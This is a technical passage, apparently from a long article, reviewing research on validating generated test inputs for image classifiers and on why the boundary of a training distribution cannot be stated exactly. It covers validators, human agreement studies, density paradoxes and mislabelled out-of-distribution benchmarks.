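For house numbers, the chosen threshold wrongly rejected 2.4% of the 26,032 SVHN test images, or about 625, and wrongly accepted 6.19% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or 619. The validator caught the other 9,381 invalid images, so its precision was 9,381 / (9,381 + 625) ≈ 0.94. Its recall and F were also about 0.94. For digits and clothing, F was 0.99. These results are good, but they measure how well the score separates digits from other objects, such as clothing. Most generated tests are altered digits, which are a harder case.

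SelfOracle, a validator first developed for self-driving systems, needs no invalid data. It records the VAE's reconstruction error for every training image and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve suited to positive quantities, to those errors. The tester then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold t is the point beyond which the fitted curve g has that much area:

∫ₜ^∞ g(e) de = ε.

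Riccio and Tonella chose ε = 0.01%. If the curve fits well, a validator with this setting rejects about 6 of the 60,000 MNIST training images.

SelfOracle therefore lets the tester decide how many ordinary inputs to reject, but doesn't indicate how many invalid ones it will accept. DAIV balances both errors, but only for the particular invalid data chosen. The two methods can give very different results. Of 100 altered house numbers from one generator, SelfOracle accepted 99 and DAIV accepted 51. According to Riccio and Tonella, nearly all of these images had characteristics found in 99.99% of the training images, yet DAIV placed half of them closer to CIFAR-10.

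Researchers can also compare scoring methods without choosing a threshold. For each possible threshold, they plot the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. The area under this receiver operating characteristic curve, or *AUROC*, equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose three in-distribution inputs have anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs have scores of 3 and 5. The OOD input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A method that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

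The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are, which AUROC does not reflect. Suppose a validator receives 10,000 inputs, of which 200 are OOD, and its threshold catches 90% of the OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 180 OOD inputs and 98 of the 9,800 ordinary ones, so 65% of its 278 alarms are correct. If only 20 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the same validator would raise 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If 4,200 were OOD, more than 98% of its alarms would be correct.

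The low rates matter most when a validator checks the inputs to a network in use. In a suite of generated tests, OOD inputs are often far more common. Dola and colleagues suggest placing the validator in front of the deployed network, where it would return an error for OOD inputs, much as a square-root function does for negative numbers. Testers would then test the network only on inputs the validator should accept, and test the validator on a wider range.

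### How many generated tests fail the check

Dola and colleagues applied DAIV to the output of three test generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which they ran on four digit classifiers and four house-number classifiers. The networks had between 52 and 28,884 units. DeepXplore alters an image to make several networks trained for the same task give different outputs, and to activate more units. It can change the lighting, cover part of the image with a small patch (occlusion) or add several small rectangles (blackout). DLFuzz changes the pixels slightly and keeps the result close to the original. DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic analysis of its calculations. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 images per data set, while DeepConcolic worked from a single image for up to 12 hours.

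The rejection rates behind the study's 42% average varied widely. DAIV rejected every DeepConcolic test. For digits, it rejected more than 90% of the occlusion tests and fewer than 1% of the blackout tests. It rejected 94% and 63% of the lighting tests on two of the digit networks and under 1% on the other two. It rejected 36% to 46% of the DLFuzz tests on three digit networks, under 1% on the fourth, and 9% to 20% on the house-number networks.

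The figures also depend on the validator. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, it rejected all of the DLFuzz digit tests and more than 60% of the DLFuzz house-number tests, but fewer DeepXplore tests than the VAE had. PixelCNN++ had separated digits from clothing as well as the VAE, with an F-measure of 0.99, so good performance on the calibration data did not show how either validator would treat altered digits. The two data sets were also relatively favourable. Dola and colleagues chose them partly because density can mislead. For example, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can give house numbers a higher density than images like those it was trained on.

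### Coverage from the rejected tests

Many generators are designed to raise coverage. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, this approach rests on the assumption that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes errors easier to find. But rejected tests can raise coverage too. DeepXplore's rejected tests raised it from 36 to 42 of the 52 units in the small digit classifier (0.692 to 0.808).

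Dola and colleagues found similar effects with finer measures. One divides the range of outputs that each unit produced during training into 100 bins and counts how many bins the tests reach. On the same small classifier, the accepted DeepXplore tests reached 11.3% of the bins and the rejected ones reached 58%. Two other measures count outputs outside the range seen in training, so a search that maximises either of them will tend to move away from the training data.

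Across all networks, generators and measures, the rejected tests matched or exceeded the coverage of the accepted ones in 72% of comparisons. But a third of these comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests, so its rejected tests could not have lower coverage. In the published figures for the other two generators, rejected tests matched or exceeded accepted ones in 38 of 64 comparisons (59%), with 27 of 32 for DeepXplore and 11 of 32 for DLFuzz. High coverage from rejected tests therefore comes mainly from DeepXplore's stronger alterations.

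Coverage still guides new test generators. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared 84 combinations of data set, coverage measure and method of choosing which image to alter next. They altered images with effects such as fog, rain and motion blur, and did not strictly limit how far pixel values could change, because weather affects the whole image. They look for "corner cases", which they define as rare inputs from low-probability regions that the network gets wrong. A validator with a density threshold would tend to reject such inputs because they are rare, so a tester who combines the two methods may discard many of the tests the search was meant to find.

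### Steering the search towards accepted tests

Instead of filtering the tests afterwards, Dola and colleagues built the validator into DeepXplore's search. DeepXplore alters an image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases an objective. They added the reconstruction probability to that objective:

new objective = original objective + λ × p(x),

where λ sets the weight of likeness to the training data. The program repeats the steps up to 30 times and keeps an image only if it causes an error and p(x) reaches the threshold.

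From the same 200 starting images, the new version produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests for the digit networks and 1.6 times as many for the house-number networks. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7, because the original version spent much of its time on images that the validator then rejected. Neuron coverage from accepted tests was equal or higher on all eight networks. However, the VAE that guided the search was also the validator. The gains show that the search can produce images the VAE accepts, but they don't show whether people would find those images easier to read.

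Zhang and colleagues later had people judge the results of a similar method. They combined DeepXplore and DLFuzz with whichever of four validators had agreed best with people on each kind of test. They tried eight combinations, using digits and images from a driving data set. In four of these, the share of tests that people accepted rose by 2 to 10 percentage points. In the other four it stayed the same, but people had already accepted at least 99% of those tests. Dola and colleagues counted accepted tests rather than measuring their share of all tests produced, so the two gains are not directly comparable. Still, the human judgements suggest that the original generators had produced far fewer unreadable images than the validators' rejections implied.

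### Validators compared with people

Riccio and Tonella tested this directly with five generators and three data sets. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values of a model that generates images. DeepJanus converts a digit into a set of curves, moves the curves' control points and draws the digit again. Each generator produced 100 misclassified tests from images of the digit 5 for MNIST and another 100 for SVHN. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, each generator except DeepJanus produced 20 tests from pictures of pizza.

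Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing service. Two people looked at each image and either picked a class or said the image did not belong to the task. The researchers discarded images when the two people disagreed about their validity, and excluded anyone who failed a simple attention check.

On average, the two validators accepted 84% of the tests. The averages for individual generators were much less uniform, as these six cases show.

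| Generator and data | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People accepted | Valid tests that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, digits | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DeepXplore, house numbers | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| DeepJanus, digits | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |

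The assessors agreed on 93 of the DeepXplore digits, accepting 75 and rejecting 18. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 accepted images and SelfOracle rejected 60, often because the background was no longer completely black. Both validators accepted all 18 images that the assessors rejected. Riccio and Tonella note that DeepXplore's lighting change made some images almost completely white or black. A VAE that has learned black backgrounds can easily rebuild an almost black image, which may explain why the validators accepted some of the 18.

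DeepJanus worked well on MNIST, where its redrawn digits look like the originals, but it turned colour photographs of house numbers into black-and-white outlines. People could still read a digit in 46 of the 76 outlines on which they agreed, but neither validator accepted any of those 46. On ImageNet, the validators accepted some Sinvad pictures that were incoherent patches of familiar textures, because a VAE trained on ImageNet learns enough small-scale features to rebuild almost anything. For DAIV's second data set, Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities' faces, but the VAE rebuilt many of those well too, so no threshold separated the two sets cleanly. The ImageNet sample is small, however, as the assessors agreed on only 10 of the 20 Sinvad images and rejected 4.

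Overall, the validators agreed with people in 78% of cases, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the tests. Using the published counts, and averaging over generators as the study does, a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with people on 96% of the digits, 81% of the house numbers and 87% of the ImageNet pictures. DAIV agreed with people on 67%, 70% and 87%, and SelfOracle on 83%, 76% and 87%, so neither did better than accepting everything on any data set. On digits and ImageNet, people rejected 25 images in total, and both validators accepted all of them. They did better on house numbers, where DAIV rejected 40 of the 70 images that people rejected, and SelfOracle rejected 29.

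The four validators that Zhang and colleagues studied gave similar results. Their agreement with people ranged from 49% to 77%.

| Validator | Type of score | Digits | Driving images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Density | 49% | 62% |
| DAIV | Reconstruction | 51% | 60% |
| DeepSVDD | Distance | 69% | 77% |
| DeepKNN | Distance | 72% | 72% |
| Accepting everything (calculated) | None | 84% | 75% |

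The distance methods did best, and Zhang and colleagues recommend them for complex images, where modelling or rebuilding every pixel is harder. The only method that beat accepting every input was DeepSVDD, on driving images. No method was reliable across generators. People rejected all 100 of Sinvad's driving images as too blurry, while DAIV and DeepSVDD accepted all of them and DeepKNN accepted 99. PixelCNN++ correctly rejected 75 of them, but it also rejected every DLFuzz driving image, all of which people had accepted.

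People's verdicts also depend on the question they are asked. For the driving images, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a camera was likely to capture such a scene in real driving, a question about realism as much as validity. Even for digits, people accepted all of Sinvad's tests in one of the two studies and 52% in the other, although the studies used different classifiers and answer options.

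These comparisons suggest that the 42% in Dola and colleagues' study measures unlikeness to the training data. In Riccio and Tonella's later study, DAIV rejected 65% of DeepXplore's digit tests and 63% of DLFuzz's, while people accepted 81% and 100% respectively. The 42% probably also includes some unreadable images. DAIV rejected every test from DeepConcolic, which Riccio and Tonella did not study, and the examples that Dola and colleagues print from it are heavily distorted.

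### Tests whose right answer has changed

A valid test input can still give a misleading result if its label is wrong. Generators usually alter an image with a known label and keep that label, on the assumption that it still applies. But a generator may turn a 5 into a clear 1. If the network then answers "1", the program records a failure even though the network is right.

On house numbers, the five generators kept the label of only 38% of their valid tests on average. People accepted 90% of Sinvad's images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. A validator based on the training data cannot detect these label changes, because it should accept a clear 1 even if the image started as a 5. DLFuzz, which makes very small changes to pixels, kept the label of 99% of its valid digits. Sinvad moves through the latent space without staying within the values seen in training, and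 Riccio and Tonella think this may explain its poor results.

The way these searches work makes the problem likely. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, use the score

f(x) = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class.

The program changes the latent values of an image to reduce the score f(x), and stops when the score falls below zero, because the classifier then assigns the image to another class. The program can reach a negative score by finding a 5 that the classifier misclassifies or by gradually turning the 5 into a 3, and the score does not favour the first outcome over the second.

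Maryam and colleagues compared three image generators within this search: a VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and Stable Diffusion. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a text description. Because automated validators ignore changes of label, the researchers instead had 364 people assess the images, with two people per image. The table gives the number of misclassified tests, out of the total, that both people considered valid and labelled with the original class. These results are for the larger of two starting step sizes.

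| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on both kinds of digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it had difficulty adapting to MNIST because its original training used colour images. On house numbers, it caused a misclassification from every usable starting image, but only 4 of the 95 results were genuine errors. A tester who counted only misclassifications would have ranked it level with the VAE and slightly above the GAN on that task.

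### Comparing a test with its original

Checking for a changed label requires comparing the test image with the image it was made from. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues developed a validator that makes this comparison and refers uncertain cases to people (*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, 2025). They worked with a company that uses neural networks to find defects in power-grid equipment. The company had 847 photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how its system would perform in Canadian weather, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths each. This produced 847 × 9 = 7,623 images.

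Some of the new images were whiteouts in which even an expert could not have found a defect, and others had snowflakes in nonsensical places. Two trained labellers first rejected images with missing equipment, severe distortion or invented objects. Ghobari and colleagues dropped the roughly 13% of images on which the labellers disagreed. Company experts then checked that cracked insulators still looked cracked and sound ones did not look damaged, which the labellers lacked the knowledge to judge. In the end, 54.2% of 6,493 images were valid.

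The validator calculates 13 measures for each pair of original and altered images, including differences in pixels, texture and features, and a VAE's reconstruction error. A simple classifier learns from human labels which combinations of these measures indicate a valid image. The validator keeps a label when the classifier's confidence is high enough, sends a batch of the doubtful cases to a person, retrains the classifier on the answers and repeats until no images are left.

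When people labelled 19.5% of the power-grid images, 96% of all verdicts were correct, and when they labelled 43%, 99% were. These totals count the human labels as correct because the experiment took them from the existing verdicts. On the images that the program decided alone, accuracy works out at about 95% and 98%. Accepting every image would have been right only 54.2% of the time, so this validator provides information that the earlier ones often did not. In a separate comparison on images outside the training sets, using several measures without further human answers improved accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points over using the VAE's error alone.

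How much labeling people must do depends on the images. Ghobari and colleagues also tried the method on small CIFAR-10 images, which people had sorted into cars and other things after seeing each one for at most a fifth of a second. An altered image counted as valid if people gave it the same label as the original. People had to label 82.1% of the images to reach 99% accuracy on this set.

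## Why the edge of a distribution cannot be stated exactly

The validators in these studies often disagreed about the same altered digit. Better models of the training data would remove some of this disagreement, but most of the obstacles to drawing an exact line between in-distribution and OOD inputs would remain even if the tester knew the training distribution perfectly.

### Many distributions fit the same sample

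Testers have only examples from the training distribution, and many distributions fit the same examples. One such distribution gives each of the 60,000 MNIST training images a probability of 1/60,000 and everything else a probability of zero. Almost every new picture of a digit is then OOD, including those in MNIST's own test set. Another distribution places a small bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around each training image. A Gaussian density becomes tiny far from its centre but never reaches zero, so this distribution excludes nothing. The tester can't determine from the 60,000 images alone how wide to make the clouds.

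The absence of a kind of image from the sample doesn't prove that it lies outside the training distribution either. MNIST contains no digits on grey paper. If such digits made up a share p of the training distribution, the chance of drawing none in 60,000 independent draws would be (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 1 in 20,000. A 5 on grey paper could therefore be a rare member of the training distribution that happened not to be drawn.

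The edge of a distribution could be defined as the boundary of its *support*, the set of inputs whose density is above zero, but a finite sample won't show where that boundary is. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, accept that an input outside the support would arguably be an anomaly. They also accept that one could assume, as other researchers have, that the objects in CIFAR-10 and the house numbers in SVHN have separate supports. But even the slightest Gaussian noise on either data set makes its density positive everywhere, and deep density models spread probability over the whole input space even without added noise.

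Testers can instead choose a region that contains most of the probability, such as 95%, but there are infinitely many such regions. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the range from −1.96 to 1.96 contains 95%. So does everything below 1.645, and so does everything except the strip between −0.063 and 0.063, where the density is highest. Choosing among these regions requires a further rule, and the usual one is to keep the points with the highest density.

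### Where the density is high but the samples are not

This rule breaks down in high dimensions. A standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, one for each MNIST pixel, has a density proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from zero. The density is therefore highest at zero. But the squared distance of a sample is

r² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₇₈₄²,

and each term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The sum has a mean of 784 and a standard deviation of about 40, so nearly all samples lie between 26 and 30 units from zero, close to √784 = 28. The density at zero is e³⁹², or about 10¹⁷⁰, times the density at a distance of 28. Still, nobody would ever draw a sample near zero, because the region around it has so little volume. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, warn against confusing low density with a lack of samples for this reason.

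A similar effect appears with real images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that converts an image into an equally long list of numbers by reversible steps and can calculate the image's density exactly. They reported densities in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

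| Glow trained on | Tested on | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

In both cases, the model gave a higher density to data it had not trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole range of scores for house numbers was higher, so a few odd images cannot explain the gap. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density. Dola and colleagues used this pairing to calibrate their validator, which may be one reason it worked so well there.

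Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Zhang and Wischik show why this is enough with a one-dimensional example. If p is the density of a standard Gaussian, then

E[log p(X)] = −½ log 2π − ½ E[X²].

For data from the same Gaussian, E[X²] is 1. For data from a narrower Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.01, so the narrower data have a higher average log density under the first Gaussian. Zhang and Wischik conclude that the image results are not a paradox. They consider density a reasonable way to find outliers, but inputs from another distribution need not be outliers.

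Some of the same researchers offered a reply in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). Instead of asking for a high density, a typicality test accepts a batch of N inputs if their average log density is close to the average for the whole distribution:

| H + (1/N) × [log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_N)] | ≤ ε,

where H is minus the distribution's average log density and ε is the tolerance. In the 784-dimensional example, this test would reject the point at zero, whose log density is about 20 standard deviations above average.

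But the test will also accept some odd points. The point (28, 0, 0, …, 0) has r² = 784, so its log density is exactly average, even though its first coordinate is 28 standard deviations from the mean. The test can also fail on whole data sets. The 2019 paper shows that, with enough inputs, the test will detect another distribution unless that distribution's typical inputs all fall within the range that is typical for the model. A model of very varied data has a large typical range, so the test is more likely to miss another distribution.

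Other corrections adjust the density itself. One that Zhang and Wischik discuss adds the length L(x) of the compressed image file, in bits, to the log density:

S(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x).

Simple images tend to have high densities and short files, so the file-length term offsets the advantage that the density term gives them. According to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), this and other well-known corrections still reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers.

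Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work: the difference between density and typicality, errors in the fitted models, and the dominance of low-level features that different data sets share. The problem may be less common outside images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats it as rare in tabular data.

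### Density depends on the encoding

A density also depends on how the input is written down. Suppose x is a brightness that can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal density. If software stores y = x² instead, no information is lost, because x = √y. But squaring pushes dark values closer together and spreads bright ones apart. The density of y is

p(y) = 1 / (2√y) = 1 / (2x),

which is 50 at x = 0.01 and about 0.62 at x = 0.81. Two brightnesses that had the same density now differ by a factor of 81. In an image of 784 independent pixels, the factors multiply. An image with every pixel at 0.01 would become 81⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁴⁹⁶, times as dense as one with every pixel at 0.81, although both show the same things as before.

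Le Lan and Dinh prove that such changes can produce almost any ranking of the inputs. They assume continuous inputs, a density above zero throughout the input space, and a convex space, which means that the straight line between any two inputs stays inside it. Let s(x) be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. There is then a continuous, reversible encoding in which the density at every input equals s(x). Their construction replaces only the last coordinate, x_D, with

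z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) [p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t)] dt.

This stretches the axis at each point by a factor of p/s, which divides the density there by the same factor, changing it from p to p ÷ (p/s) = s. Somebody could therefore choose s so that the inputs people consider anomalous receive the highest densities.

Changing how inputs are encoded can change their densities even when the overall shape of the distribution stays the same. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, for any two points in the interior, some encoding swaps their densities and leaves the distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they use the same densities. Another encoding makes the distribution uniform on a box with sides of length 1. Every input then has a density of 1, and the typicality test accepts all of them.

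One of the paper's examples needs no unusual encoding. It uses generated coloured pixels, of which about one in 1,001 is white and the rest are close to black. (The paper prints the share as 1001⁻³, but the densities it reports require 1/1001.) The near-black colours fill a cube with sides of 10 units, and the whites fill one with sides of 1 unit. White pixels are 1,000 times rarer but occupy a thousandth of the volume, so the two groups have equal density. Even a perfect density model would therefore not flag the white pixels, although most people would notice them at once.

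Le Lan and Dinh's argument explicitly assumes that, given unlimited data, whether something is anomalous should not depend on which reversible encoding describes it. A critic could reply that some encodings are better than others, for instance those in which distances match the differences people perceive. *Forte* (2024), which applies typicality to features from trained networks and reports better results than earlier methods, can be read as assuming that its features provide such an encoding. But justifying that choice requires knowledge that the density doesn't contain, which is Le Lan and Dinh's main point.

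Digital images partly avoid this problem. There are finitely many of them, so each has a probability rather than a density, and reversible recoding doesn't change that probability. But the probabilities still depend on how finely the software divides the brightness scale and on which camera frames become identical when it shrinks them to 28 × 28 pixels.

The ratio of two densities avoids the problem more completely. If q is the density of some background distribution, a new encoding changes p and q by the same factor, which cancels in p/q. Suppose that q(x) = 2x in the brightness example. The ratio is 1/(2x) before squaring. After squaring, p is 1/(2x) and q is 1, so the ratio is the same. However, the tester has to supply q, which means guessing what OOD inputs look like. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance against a completely unspecified alternative, so some guess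 is unavoidable.

### Different in what respect?

Choosing a background distribution means deciding what kind of difference matters, and the term "out-of-distribution" doesn't specify one. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the term has no generally agreed, precise definition. Covariate shift (the 5 on grey paper) and semantic shift (the letter B) are two possibilities. A third is *concept shift*, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. In parts of Europe, for example, people write a 1 with a long upward stroke that an American reader might take for a 7. If the digit reader were moved from America to one of those places, the correct answer for the same image could change, and a validator that scores only the image couldn't detect this.

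In *label shift*, only the frequency of the answers changes. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is moved to a country with more pedestrians, where every image might look familiar. They also distinguish all such shifts from the limits of a model's competence. A model can fail on an input that was rare in training even when the training and test distributions are identical.

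In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) argue that defining out-of-distribution (OOD) data by a difference in distribution, as is standard, covers too many cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that developers whose method copes with transformed data, such as blurred photographs, may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general.

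Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that popular detectors don't measure any of these differences directly. Many reuse a classifier trained only on in-distribution data. Some compute distance scores from the classifier's features, while others measure the uncertainty of its label predictions.

Experiments by Li and colleagues show that feature distance and uncertainty can both mislead. The group trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between features to detect dogs. The AUROC was only 0.537, barely better than chance. Separating cats from vehicles doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs, so the network had not learned them. Uncertainty can also be high for in-distribution inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the classifier's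 choice of label uncertain. Uncertainty scores separated these images from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Adding an "anything else" class helps only when its examples resemble the inputs the network later has to reject. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

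Larger networks with more varied training detect OOD inputs better. To estimate the limit of this improvement, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both in-distribution and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult ImageNet test was below 0.95. They call the remaining gap irreducible, but a linear classifier is not the best possible one, and a curved boundary might separate some of the same features. They also note that a dog is clearly distinguishable from a truck. The result is therefore evidence of a limit on detectors that use a classifier's features, more than on OOD detection in general.

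Density models have a different weakness. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features fit the training data less well, it got steadily better at detecting OOD images. The density p(x) describes how the training data are spread out, but OOD detection depends on whether x is more likely to have come from another distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin et al., 2022) proposes judging monitors in use by how many wrong predictions they discard instead of by how well they detect OOD inputs.

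### Benchmarks that put the line in the wrong place

Researchers compare detectors using test sets of images already labelled as OOD. According to *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023), there is no clear definition of a good data set for this purpose. Many of the labels are wrong even under a fairly simple definition of OOD. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) count an image as OOD for ImageNet if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets by eye, leaving out unclear cases.

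| "OOD" test set | Contents | Images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes from 50 kinds of environment | 59.5% |
| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | Classes chosen by distance in a hierarchy of words | 53.4% |
| Textures | Things that show one of 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that a classifier got confidently wrong | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Images that people had labelled as OOD | 4.9% |
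| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the percentages near the top have a margin of error of about five points, so the share for SSB-easy could be slightly below half.

Some errors come from overlapping class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others come from additional objects in the picture, such as a plate in a photograph of a table knife. Many of the "striped" images in Textures show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores did no better than chance on the striped images.

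Such errors penalise good detectors. One of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples is a picture of oranges behind a flying fox, a bat that is not among the ImageNet classes. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A weaker network labelled the picture a squirrel monkey, but was scored as correct because its confidence was low.

Mislabelled images have a large effect on scores. Researchers often set a detector's threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution images, then measure its error rate as the share of OOD images it also accepts. About 57% of the images in Species are in-distribution but labelled OOD, so a detector that made no mistakes on true OOD images would still have a measured error rate of about 0.57 × 0.95 = 54%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from their Species sample, the error rate of a confidence-based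 detector fell by 25.6 percentage points and that of a distance-based one by 33.2.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a cleaner test set, NINCO, by inspecting every image themselves. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. No amount of checking could settle some cases, however. ImageNet's orangutan class has several keywords, including the general word "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits the first but not the second. They excluded such cases from NINCO, along with images in which they could not tell whether an ImageNet object was present. This makes the benchmark fairer but removes the images closest to the boundary, so a high score on NINCO is weak evidence of how a detector handles them.

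Their definition also differs from one based on the training distribution. A crude cartoon of a dog contains an ImageNet object, so they would not count it as OOD, although it may look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet. The same cartoon could correctly count as OOD in a benchmark for covariate shift.

### No sudden drop in accuracy

If a network worked well up to a certain point and then failed, testers could use that point as the edge. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) looked for such a point by testing five networks on 1,000 random ImageNet images, degraded in ten ways at ten strengths each. The degradations included blur, noise, darkening and patches that hid part of the picture, and the networks had no special training to handle them.

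Accuracy generally declined over a range of strengths of each change, and the shape of the decline varied. With Gaussian blur, it fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off well above random guessing. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch that covered the same area. Some declines were fairly abrupt, but they happened at different strengths for different networks. Two of the networks stayed relatively accurate when brightness changed, while Inception did badly on brightness but relatively well on noise. Testers who defined the edge as the point where accuracy fell below a fixed level would therefore get a different edge for each network and each kind of change.

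Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. It got 5% of words wrong on clear recordings of people reading aloud, 23% on speakers with Indian accents and 43% on recordings with simulated noise. Human listeners got 6%, 22% and 31% wrong on the same recordings. As Lohn notes, the training data may have included similar accents and noise, so these recordings may not all have been OOD.

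These systems are now old, and current ones would produce different curves, though average accuracy should still decline gradually. The classification of a single image can change from right to wrong at one precise strength of blur, but that strength varies from image to image, so averaging over 1,000 images smooths out the jumps. A gradual average decline doesn't mean that every nearby input is safe, because small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can still cause errors.

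Lohn suggests certifiers could replace the single boundary with levels, from in-distribution through "near-distribution" to "very far OOD". They would estimate how often inputs at each level occur in use and set an acceptable failure rate for each. This fits the gradual decline better, but someone still has to decide where each level begins.

### What a tester can state

A tester can still set an exact cutoff by choosing a score, a set of reference data and an error rate. Suppose the tester sets aside 999 MNIST training images at random before building a validator. The validator then scores these images and rejects any new input that scores as more anomalous than the tenth most anomalous of them. If a new image comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten and being wrongly rejected is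 10/1,000, or 1% (ignoring ties).

This calculation works for any score, even a poor one, and it doesn't require the tester to know the training distribution. But like SelfOracle's threshold, it limits only false alarms. To work out how many OOD inputs the validator will miss, the tester needs to specify an alternative distribution. Zhang and Wischik cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma: for a fixed false-alarm rate, the test with the fewest misses compares the input's densities under the two distributions.

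Li and colleagues use an example in which the in-distribution data come from a standard Gaussian and the OOD data come from a Gaussian with the same width and a mean of 2. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a density rule rejects values beyond ±1.96 and catches about 52% of the OOD data. The ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density rises with x, so a ratio rule rejects everything above 1.645 and catches 64%. But if the OOD data turn out to have a mean of −2, the density rule still catches 52%, while the ratio rule catches about 0.01%.

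The reference data also affect the result. If the tester adds digits on grey paper to the reference data, the grey 5 may no longer count as OOD, even though the network has never trained on such digits. To make a verdict on the grey 5 reproducible, a tester could report that DeepKNN, with k = 50 and 59,001 MNIST training images as its reference data, classified it as OOD at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

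## Unrealistic and impossible inputs

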